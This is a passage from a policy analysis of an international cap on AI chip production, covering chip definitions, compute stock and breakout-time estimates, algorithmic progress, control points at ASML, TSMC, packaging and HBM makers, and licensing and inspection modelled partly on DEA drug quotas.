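A foundry may not know what a customer's chip will do, so the 2025 rule sets a presumption. If a chip is made on a 16-nanometre or finer process and its package will contain 30 billion transistors or more, the foundry must treat it as a restricted data-centre chip unless a datasheet from an approved designer shows otherwise. This exception matters because Apple's largest laptop processors also exceed 30 billion transistors. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the area of the dies by the transistor density of the process. For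 packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A treaty could also start with a crude physical test and allow exceptions based on evidence from the designer, provided inspectors could audit the designer's figures.

Designers might still escape the definition by splitting a chip among several packages. Splitting it within one package would not help, because TPP and the transistor count both cover everything in a package. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,582 would match one H100, and each would be below every American threshold. They would need more boards, cables and power, and they would exchange data more slowly, but a severe shortage could make that worthwhile.

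The definition would be harder to escape if it combined two tests. Any processor packaged with HBM would count, however slow it was, and so would any package above a fixed TPP, whatever its memory. The H20 would count under the memory test, and a powerful chip that kept its data in on-chip memory would count under the TPP test. To cover large numbers of small chips, regulators could apply the TPP limit to the whole server.

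### Stopping the cap from loosening

If governments preferred to count packages, they could lower the cap each year to offset better designs. TPP per package grew almost ninefold from the H100 to Rubin, or about 72% a year over four years. Holding total TPP constant would have required lowering a package cap by 42% a year, or a wafer cap by 31%. But the increase in TPP per package came in two jumps, of 2.5 and 3.5 times, so a smooth schedule would have been too strict in some years and too loose in others. Governments would also have had to guess the size of the jumps in advance.

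They could instead adjust the cap after seeing each new chip. The House committee's letter proposes a "rolling technical threshold" for exports to China, based on an annual intelligence assessment of the best chip China can make in quantity. The threshold would use TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and link speed. The easiest way to adjust a production cap for new chips is to write it in TPP from the start.

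A basket of two units would make substitution harder. Suppose a cap allowed the equivalent of a million H100s in both TPP and gigabytes of HBM. On TPP alone, the industry could make 6.7 million H20s, but the memory limit would stop it at about 830,000. It could make only 113,000 Rubin packages before reaching the TPP limit, although the memory limit would allow 278,000. The January 2026 rule also pairs arithmetic with memory. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that TPP governs how quickly and cheaply a chip can train a model, while higher memory bandwidth makes it possible to train larger models and use the chip more efficiently. However, a basket favours one ratio of memory to arithmetic, which may not suit every user.

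Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict research into chip fabrication and design to stop the improvements themselves. An international office would class each activity as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, because it made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it.

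The rule on design is the more practical of the two. A new AI chip design can't be used until a foundry makes the chip, so governments could enforce the rule by letting foundries accept only registered designs. Research on fabrication is much harder to separate from the rest of the industry, since TSMC develops its most advanced processes for phones as well as AI. Routine work to raise yields would also be difficult to classify as research. If governments had frozen AI chip design but let fabrication advance, they would have prevented the 2.2-fold part of Rubin's 8-bit gain and allowed most of the remaining 1.6-fold.

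The article's wording is also open to dispute. It restricts "only" research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, so a company could argue that a more efficient chip for medical imaging falls outside it. The version of *Article VIII* that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, covers any research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, but its two lines on chips are the same as in the other version. Neither version would make companies give up designs they already have, so a cap on packages, if adopted today, would still let them move their whole output from Blackwell to Rubin.

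### Matching the unit to the aim

Total TPP is the best main unit for slowing the growth of AI computing over several years, alongside a second limit on gigabytes of HBM. Inspectors would count packages and multiply each by its registered TPP. A plain package count would be enough for a freeze of a year or so if governments also barred new designs during that time. It would be quick to set up, and the cap would have little time to loosen.

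To lengthen breakout time, governments should instead limit how many advanced wafers and how much HBM factories are able to produce each month, because a country that withdrew could restart its idle fabs. They should do this even though both are poor measures of the computing power delivered.

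## How much would a cap slow AI development?

A cap at today's output would sharply slow the growth of the world's computing power, but the installed stock would still roughly triple. The effect on AI progress depends mostly on whether algorithms can keep improving without growing computing power, which is disputed. If they can, even a complete halt to chip production might only halve the pace of progress. If they can't, a cap at today's output could bring progress close to a stop.

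### Output and stock

If a fixed fraction of chips goes out of use each year, the stock changes like this:

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + Q

Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, makes 10 million more each year and retires a quarter of its stock each year. The stock is then 15 + 10 = 25 million after one year and 28.75 million after two. It keeps rising toward Q/d, the level at which retirements equal output, where Q is yearly output and d is the yearly retirement rate. In this example that level is 10/0.25 = 40 million, so a cap at current output would still let the stock double.

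With current figures, the stock would triple. The table below starts from a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and an output of 30 million that year, both rounded extrapolations. It assumes that a fifth of the stock is retired each year. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Output from 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
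| No cap, growing 2.5-fold a year | 115 | 280 | 690 | no limit |
| Frozen at 30 a year | 70 | 86 | 99 | 150 |
| Half, 15 a year | 55 | 59 | 62 | 75 |
| Zero | 40 | 32 | 26 | 0 |

Even at half of current output, the stock of chips would eventually grow by 50%. Governments would have to hold output below 10 million a year to shrink it. But by the end of 2029, the stock would be seven times as large with no cap as with the frozen cap.

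The retirement rate is the least certain number here because few AI chips have had time to wear out. About two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old at the end of 2025. The median leading chip trains frontier models for 3.9 years, but this is a minimum for its working life, since it can then spend years running finished models. The table assumes an average life of five years. Under frozen output, the stock would level off at 120 million if the average were four years and at 210 million if it were seven. A cap might itself lengthen chips' lives. Owners often replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity, and they would do this less if new chips were scarce.

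Frontier developers could also keep adding computing power even if the world's total were fixed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. In principle, these three companies could have quadrupled their computing power by outbidding everyone else for existing chips.

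### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that leaves an agreement would need to build the AI system the agreement forbids. Its most predictable part is the training run:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 300 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete it, and a million would take about 29 days. Preparing the data, connecting the chips and recovering from failed runs would add to both times.

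A cap on chip production can matter even where an agreement already restricts training. A limit on training governs how owners use their chips, and it stops working once a government renounces it. That government still has its chips, and their number largely determines how soon it can build the forbidden system.

For the United States, though, a cap adopted now would come too late to make a 10^27 FLOP training run slow. If the country has 72% of the stock, or 36 million H100-equivalents, it could finish the run in 19 hours. A 10^29 FLOP run would take the same chips about 80 days. If a cap held chip output constant, that time would eventually fall to about 27 days. Without a cap, it would fall to about six days by the end of 2029, while five years of zero output would lengthen it to about 245 days. A cap would therefore preserve breakout time mainly for systems that need much more computing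 power than today's.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause AI development, and the follower then secretly resumes. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The time shrinks, even though the capability gap stays the same, because the follower's computing power keeps growing during the pause, which speeds up its research.

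A shorter catch-up time means inspectors must detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost to both countries after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the period to 31.8 months. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario and takes the initial 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

A production cap would slow AI development. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power. If chip production were held constant instead, the total stock of computing power would grow by 72% in two years, which would raise research speed by 31%. Without the cap, Gan's scenario reaches the same increase in less than five months.

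### How fast is software improving?

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation. Estimates of its speed differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, infer that algorithms have made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate, but for how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. A critic replied that a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of that result. The critic argued that these models had used so much computation to make up for weak algorithms that later developers could match them with much less.

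For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, slightly less than a doubling each year. The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

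The NanoGPT speedrun shows how far software improvements can speed up training on fixed hardware. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises an analysis of the contest by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants made training 31 times as fast, or about 6.5-fold a year. Part of this gain may be specific to one small model that many people had tuned. Contestants could also test their ideas on other machines, so the total computing power they used was not fixed.

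Newer data suggest that progress has accelerated at the frontier. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models on a sample of its own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), a METR analysis, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

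Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this acceleration does not reflect better algorithms alone. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. If so, the steep section is partly a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide up text, which can affect the scores.

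Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although almost three years of progress separate them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models with equal pretraining loss and finds that their capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models. A cap that mainly prevented larger pretraining runs would still let models improve after pretraining, though reinforcement learning needs chips too.

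### Does better software need more chips?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. New ideas also get harder to find, so experiments have to keep growing to maintain the same rate of improvement. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, so do AI capabilities. The model also rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster on a fixed stock of hardware.

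Some improvements also deliver their full benefit only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, developers would never get the larger gain. Patel and Han likewise think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more computing power.

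Davidson nevertheless expects scale to matter little, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and training runs do not grow much in that time. In another invented example, new algorithms appear three times as efficient as last year's when a company tests them at this year's scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale.

The best evidence that software progress can speed up without a matching increase in chips comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra's summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own research work is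 probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra guesses that AI had to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to achieve this, because experiments still take computing power and ideas get harder to find.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) concludes that these findings rule out the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck, but that one could still appear later. The findings are weaker evidence about a production cap, because the world's stock of chips was growing very fast throughout the period. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a smaller stock would mean fewer of them as well as fewer experiments. Research may therefore depend more on hardware when AI does it than it did when people did.

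### Are there already enough chips?

The world may already own enough chips to build a dangerous AI system, in which case a cap would come too late. The 50 million H100-equivalents are 500 times the 100,000 that could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 290 days. Scher and colleagues note that near-frontier models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took only about 4 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, then in three years a result that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take about 2.3 × 10^25, and 2,300 H100s could produce it in the same 290 days. A completely new learning method might need even fewer chips.

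Even if chip production stopped and retirements shrank the stock by a fifth each year, better software would each year make the remaining chips 3.5 times as productive. The stock's effective computing power (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) would still grow 2.8-fold a year. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict algorithm research as well as training.

Supporters of a cap can accept all of this and reply that slower growth still gives the world more time. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need. If it would need a thousand times what developers have now, the speed of growth matters a great deal. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. Those probabilities depend on assumed inputs, and the pause stops development completely. Only slowing development has a drawback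 in the same model, because the world spends longer with each dangerous generation of AI while safety research catches up.

### Estimates of the delay

The most detailed published estimate comes from Whitfill and colleagues. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. If OpenAI's computing power grows as slowly as the company's spending forecasts imply, AI systems would complete month-long tasks at that rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecast assumes that spending grows more slowly but never stops growing, so a strict cap could have a larger effect. The dates are doubtful because they extend a trend from 2019 to 2025, and progress has accelerated since.

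Other published figures have a weaker basis. A participant in an online forum guessed, without a model, that stopping all processor production would make the wait for vastly superhuman AI 1.3 to 3 times as long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, but that estimate is for one country halting AI development, not for a worldwide cap on chips.

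The stock figures above give a rough range for the effect of a worldwide cap. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of hardware, then at the growth rates for 2027, effective computing power would take about 13 months to grow tenfold without a cap, 17 months with chip output frozen, 20 with output halved and 27 with no production. If research speed instead depends on the square root of computing power, as Gan and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) both assume, research at the end of 2028 would be 1.8 times as fast without a cap as with output frozen, and three times as fast as with no production.

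In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a cap would slow AI development far more. Time horizons and computing power grew at nearly the same rate in their data, so if the stock of chips only tripled, AI would eventually be able to do tasks only about three times as long. On the trend up to 2025, that increase took 11 months. A single developer could exceed this limit for a while by buying a larger share of the world's chips.

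## Which suppliers could hold output down?

TSMC's packaging plants and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory could each hold down the output of AI chips within months, with little direct harm to other products. ASML could not do so by refusing to sell EUV machines, because the existing machines would keep running for many years and AI chips need only a small part of their capacity. ASML would have more effect if it withdrew the engineers and spare parts its customers depend on, but that would disrupt the production of phones and laptops as well as AI chips.

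### ASML's machines

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to the *Financial performance* section of its 2025 annual report. Its yearly sales from 2018 through 2025 add up to about 300 machines, most of which are probably still working. In the *Strategic report* section, ASML estimates that about 95% of the lithography systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all the machines of one model from the early 1990s.

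Of the 48 machines, 44 were standard "low-NA" machines, which print today's AI dies. (NA, or numerical aperture, describes how well a machine's optics gather and focus light.) The other four were High-NA machines, which can draw finer lines but expose only half the usual area at a time. An 800-square-millimetre die does not fit in that area, so High-NA machines add little capacity for the largest AI dies. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* identifies this limit as the only open question about demand for them. Intel already uses High-NA machines in volume production for some layers of a laptop processor, as ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July.

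EUV machines are becoming faster and more expensive. ASML's EUV revenue grew by about €3.3 billion in 2025, or 39% according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. That implies total revenue of about €11.8 billion, or €245 million a machine. The number of machines sold rose by only 9%. Much of the remaining growth came from a newer model, the NXE:3800E, which exposes 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and costs correspondingly more. A quota on the number of machines would therefore loosen over time as each machine exposed more wafers, much as a quota on packages would.

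ASML is also expanding. In April 2026, RTÉ reported that the company expected to ship 60 low-NA machines that year and to have capacity for 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised its 2026 forecast to about 65. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates these plans into about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

*ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company still expects to fall short of demand in both years, and that some customers have shown interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030. The shortage also makes it easier for ASML to raise prices. According to *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026), the increases could affect the expansion plans of TSMC, which has bet heavily on the existing type of machine.

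### What the existing machines can print

A simple formula gives a ceiling on the number of advanced wafers:

wafers per year = machines × working hours × wafers per hour ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

Suppose 300 EUV machines each run 6,500 hours a year, about three-quarters of the time, and expose 160 wafers an hour. They would make 312 million exposures a year. An advanced logic wafer needs roughly 20 exposures, so the machines could process at most 15.6 million logic wafers a year, or 1.3 million a month. Memory wafers need far fewer exposures, perhaps five each.

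AI chips use little of this. If the 30 million H100-equivalents of 2026 were all Blackwell chips, they would amount to 12 million packages. The table shows what those packages would need. It uses the earlier figure of 24 packages per logic wafer, and assumes about a terabyte of HBM per memory wafer and 15 packages per packaging wafer.

| Needed for 12 million Blackwell packages | Per year | Per month |
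|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 500,000 | 42,000 |
| Memory wafers for HBM | 2.3 million | 190,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 800,000 | 67,000 |
| EUV exposures, logic and memory | 21 million | 1.8 million |

The 21 million exposures are about 7% of the ceiling, but the real share is higher. Fabs often expose wafers for longer than they would at the rated speed, and machines sometimes wait for other equipment, so the true total might be half the ceiling. AI servers also contain ordinary processors and networking chips, which might double the exposures they need. With both adjustments, AI would use about 27% of the true total.

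The world could more than triple its output of AI chips without any new EUV machines if chipmakers gave AI chips the EUV capacity now used for other products. Some of this shift would happen without any government order, because AI companies can usually outbid phone makers for wafers. A shortage of EUV capacity would therefore hurt the makers of cheaper products before it hurt AI companies.

A halt to sales would mainly reduce future growth. If ASML delivered its last EUV machine at the end of 2026, the world would have about 365 of them, compared with about 560 by the end of 2028 if sales continued, on Morningstar's figures. The later machines are also faster, so the halt would leave rated capacity about 40% lower than it would have been. Chip buyers would notice the difference later still, because more than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the arrival in shops of chips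 from a new production line, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

Fabs could also replace some of the missing EUV machines with DUV ones. ASML has capacity for about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, which keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. It plans to expand this capacity by the same percentages as for EUV. TSMC made its first seven-nanometre chips without EUV, so a halt that covered only EUV would leave a slower and more expensive route open. (How far China could get along this route is a question for a later section.)

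A halt would affect memory makers as well as foundries. Logic fabs accounted for 66% of ASML's machine sales and memory fabs for 34%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Sales to memory makers are expected to grow faster in 2026, by more than 75% compared with more than 25% for advanced logic, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of ASML's July call with investors.

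### Upgrades and servicing

If governments stopped sales of new machines, they would also have to restrict upgrades. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, and about €8.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Part of this growth came from packages that make machines faster after delivery. If ASML could raise all 300 machines from 160 to 220 wafers an hour, the added capacity would equal that of 82 new machines, more than it expects to ship in 2026. Many of the older machines probably cannot reach that speed.

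EUV machines will probably keep getting faster. In 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV light source, which it describes as a step towards faster production. The industry is also considering larger photomasks, the plates that carry the chip pattern. With a mask twice as long, a High-NA machine could print a full-sized AI die in one exposure and would lose less time moving the wafer between exposures.

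Servicing gives ASML its strongest hold over existing output. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to replace it regularly, along with other worn parts. ASML employs support engineers near its customers' fabs, including a team in Chandler, Arizona, and is repairing more parts locally. It also supplies the software that corrects each exposure using measurements of earlier wafers.

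ASML's machines need the company's support to last as long as they do. To keep its 1990s model working until at least 2035, the company has redesigned important electronic components, recovered old documentation and reverse-engineered parts that suppliers no longer support. It also has to replace the knowledge it loses when experienced engineers retire. A fab that lost ASML's help would have to do all this itself for EUV machines, which are far more complicated.

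Little public evidence exists on how fast output would then fall. A fab could use its spare parts and then take parts from some machines to keep others running, so the decline would probably take months. If 5% of the remaining machines failed each month, half would still be running after about 13 months, compared with six or seven months at a 10% failure rate.

A government determined to make AI chips could hold out longer, because it could reserve the machines that still worked for them. If AI uses 27% of EUV exposures, the fabs could lose almost three-quarters of their machines before AI output had to drop. That would take about two years if they lost 5% of their remaining machines each month. Cutting off service would therefore be a poor way to stop a determined state quickly, but it would make production in secret or in open breach of the cap expensive and short-lived.

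ASML may also be able to switch machines off remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had assured Dutch officials it could do this to TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. A remote shutdown would work much faster than ending maintenance, unless the owner had already isolated the machines. But it suits a war better than a production cap, because a disabled machine prints no chips, including those for phone makers and hospitals.

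### TSMC's wafers

TSMC could restrict AI chips far more precisely than ASML could. Every chip design has its own set of photomasks, so TSMC can tell which design it is printing on each wafer. It could limit wafer starts for AI dies and keep making everything else. ASML estimates that a wafer can spend up to six months in production, so the limit could take that long to reduce output.

TSMC would still have plenty of business. It told investors that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. It was planning for much more business, and in January 2026 it expected to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. If the cap covered only AI dies, TSMC could use much of the new capacity for phone, laptop and server processors, provided it found enough customers.

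A limit on all advanced wafers would be a much worse tool. AI dies need about 42,000 logic wafers a month, while ASML expects fabs worldwide to add capacity for an average of 780,000 wafer starts a month, for chips of all kinds, every year until 2030. Even a severe cut in wafers might barely reduce the supply of AI chips, because AI designers would outbid other buyers for the rest. AI's share of EUV capacity is also rising. ASML's chief executive says that AI accelerators are moving from TSMC's four-nanometre process to one that needs more lithography.

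Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives to TSMC. Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla, and Intel now mass-produces its own processors on 18A, its most advanced process. Neither could quickly absorb TSMC's orders. A design for one foundry's process does not work on another's, so Nvidia would have to redesign its chips, which takes a year or longer, and then wait for production. A cap on TSMC alone would limit output for perhaps two years before its rivals began to weaken it.

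### Advanced packaging

A limit on TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines would work faster, reducing deliveries within weeks. Nearly everything that goes through these lines is an AI chip or something closely related, such as a supercomputer processor, so phone makers would not have to change their plans. Industry analysts put CoWoS capacity at about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected it to exceed 100,000 by the end of 2026. The 67,000 a month in the table above would fill most of that capacity.

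But packaging is also the easiest of these steps for another company to copy. The wiring that joins the dies is much coarser than the patterns on the dies, so packaging plants can print it with old types of lithography. ASML's first machine designed for advanced packaging, the XT:260, uses light with a wavelength of 365 nanometres, nearly 30 times that of EUV. ASML shipped it in 2025 and advertises up to four times the productivity of existing equipment.

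Other firms already offer advanced packaging. TSMC passes some packaging work to ASE of Taiwan and has an agreement with Amkor of the United States, while Intel offers its own method of joining dies. These firms lack TSMC's scale and experience with the largest packages, but a tight cap would give customers a strong reason to help them catch up. An agreement to cap production would have to cover them from the start.

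Fabs may also take over some of the work of packaging plants. ASML describes growing interest in wafer bonding, which fuses whole wafers, such as one of logic and one of memory, into a single stack before it is cut into dies. It expects designers of AI chips to combine memory and logic in new ways, because moving data between separate chips uses so much energy. If they do, some of the work now done on CoWoS lines would move back into the fab, and a rule that limited only those lines would not cover it.

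### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is harder to replace than packaging. A maker has to produce advanced DRAM, drill thousands of tiny vertical connections through each die, thin the dies and stack about a dozen without damaging any. Even Samsung, which led the memory industry for three decades, reportedly needed about 18 months to get one version of its HBM through Nvidia's tests. Counterpoint Research put Samsung's share of HBM shipments at 17% in the second quarter of 2025, down from about 41% a year earlier. SK Hynix had 62% and Micron 21%.

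These shares have swung too widely to be a good basis for permanent quotas. The swing also shows that the three companies can readily substitute for each other. If only one of them joined a cap, the other two would take over its orders, though not immediately, because Nvidia and other designers test each supplier's memory before accepting it. All three would have to take part, with the consent of South Korea and the United States, and probably of Japan and Taiwan, where Micron makes much of its DRAM.

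HBM uses a lot of manufacturing capacity. The 12 million packages in the table need more than four memory wafers for every logic wafer. Micron has told investors that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the ordinary memory in new computers. HBM dies are larger than DDR5 dies that hold the same amount of data because they need room for vertical connections, and one bad die can ruin a whole stack.

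If governments halved HBM output, the memory makers could move about 1.1 million wafers a year back to ordinary memory, and each gigabyte of HBM they gave up would let them make three of DDR5. That would offset some of their lost revenue and help the phone and laptop makers who now compete with AI companies for memory. Demand for ordinary memory is strong enough to make the switch attractive. ASML reports that memory prices reached their highest level in at least a decade at the end of 2025, after several years in which the industry added little capacity.

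How quickly memory makers could hold down chip output depends on how much HBM buyers have stockpiled. Memory makers could reduce shipments to TSMC at once, but HBM keeps well and takes up little space, so a company that saw a cap coming would buy as much as it could. The 2026 shortage leaves little to hoard. But if governments negotiated in public for a year while production was growing, buyers might stockpile enough to weaken the cap in its first months.

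Designers could also switch to other kinds of memory, as Nvidia has done with Groq 3 and one version of Rubin. Such chips would be worse for training large models, because ordinary memory delivers data much more slowly than HBM, and memory on the logic die takes up space that the arithmetic circuits could use. An HBM cap would therefore tend to reduce the quality of AI chips as well as their number.

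### HBM or packaging?

The table compares the possible control points. The times are rough estimates for a cap that the companies obey.

| Control point | Companies | Time until AI output is affected | Effect on other chips | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | ASML | Over a year, and then only slower growth | Large | Upgrades, DUV machines, taking wafers from other products |
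| EUV servicing | ASML | Months to two years | Very large | Spare parts, reserving machines for AI |
| Logic wafers for AI | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Up to six months | Small | Redesign for another foundry, about two years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor and Intel | Weeks | Very small | New packaging lines, perhaps one to two years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | More ordinary memory | Other memory, with worse performance |

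In an emergency, a government that wanted to freeze output while it negotiated something permanent would do best to start with packaging. TSMC's management could carry out an order within weeks, and the order would affect every finished AI chip from Nvidia, Google or AMD, whichever company had made its memory.

For a cap that has to last for years, limiting HBM would work better than limiting advanced packaging. New packaging lines are much easier to build than new memory fabs, and a shortage would attract money to them. A company that wants to make HBM needs years of experience with DRAM before it can start to solve the problem of stacking. The three existing HBM makers could also use their wafers for other products, whereas TSMC's CoWoS lines would stand idle. The main drawback is that a limit on HBM wouldn't cover chips made without it, so the limit on total computing capacity would have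 to stay in place too.

The two controls also reinforce each other. A rival that secretly opened a packaging line while TSMC obeyed a cap would still need HBM, and a memory maker that exceeded its quota would need someone to package the surplus. Anyone evading the cap would have to corrupt or replace companies at both stages, usually in two countries.

Lithography is still worth including in a long agreement, because every new EUV machine adds to what idle factories could make if a government broke the agreement. Halting EUV sales from the end of 2026 would hardly affect AI chip production in the first year, but by the end of 2028 a government that broke the agreement would have about 40% less lithography capacity.

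## How would factories be licensed and their output checked?

Governments could require a licence to make AI chips, give each licence holder an annual quota, and send inspectors to compare each company's records with what its plants contain. Few plants make AI chips, but their accounts would have to be very exact, because 1% of the wafers in a fab large enough to make all the world's AI dies would yield enough dies for about 126,000 packages a year. The United States already runs a similar system for controlled medicines, and economists who study it say it worsens shortages.

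### From registration to penalties

Each producing country would begin by registering every plant that can make advanced logic dies, HBM or advanced packages. The register would describe each plant's layout, lithography machines and monthly capacity, so that inspectors could later notice an extra machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and think governments could set up a register in less than a year. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would release a plant from monitoring only after officials had overseen its closure or conversion to other work.

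The licence would then set a packaging company's quota in TPP and a memory maker's quota in gigabytes of HBM, the units suggested earlier. Logic fabs would only have to report their output. A chip should count towards the year it leaves the packaging plant, because a wafer started in the autumn may not become a finished chip until the following spring.

Every month, a fab would declare how many wafers it had started for each chip design, how many it had finished or scrapped, and where it had sent the working dies. Memory makers and packaging companies would file matching reports on stacks and packages. Inspectors would check these figures on site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could also take sample chips from the line midway through production. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*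 (2026), independent laboratories could take finished chips apart to estimate their performance. This would help show whether a chip's registered TPP is correct.

A regulator could prevent some violations by issuing only as many serial numbers as the quota allows and barring data centres from installing a package without one. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this kind of preventive enforcement to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages.

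If a producer slightly exceeded its quota, the regulator could deduct the excess, or perhaps double the excess, from the next year's quota. Deliberate cheating would need much heavier penalties. At about $35,000 each, 126,000 packages would sell for $4.4 billion. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching the seller, a fine would have to exceed $8.8 billion to outweigh those sales, ignoring production costs. Fines would not deter a government that had ordered the extra production, so other countries would have to respond by cutting off equipment and servicing.

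### The DEA's drug quotas

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits the production of opioid painkillers, stimulants and other drugs to keep them off the illegal market. The quotas matter most for Schedule II drugs, which have accepted medical uses but a high potential for abuse. Each year the DEA sets a national ceiling for each substance. According to the order for 2026 in the Federal Register (2026), the ceiling has to cover estimated medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, lawful exports and reserve stocks. The DEA then divides it among plants, with separate quotas for companies that make an active ingredient and companies that turn it into medicines. It makes several thousand allocations a year for a few dozen substances.

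Many of these drugs are scarce. Brookings' *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* reports that stimulants for attention-deficit disorder have been hard to obtain since October 2022, and that injectable morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl have been in shortage since 2017.

Marta Wosińska and Ben Graham (2026), health economists at Brookings, mostly blame the way the DEA runs the system. The agency releases quotas in instalments, some of which arrive too late for companies to use, and unused quota expires. If a batch fails, the company may need extra quota to replace it, and approval can take months if the national ceiling also has to rise. The DEA once tried to allocate ingredient purchases quarterly, but gave up within months because the schedule threatened the morphine supply.

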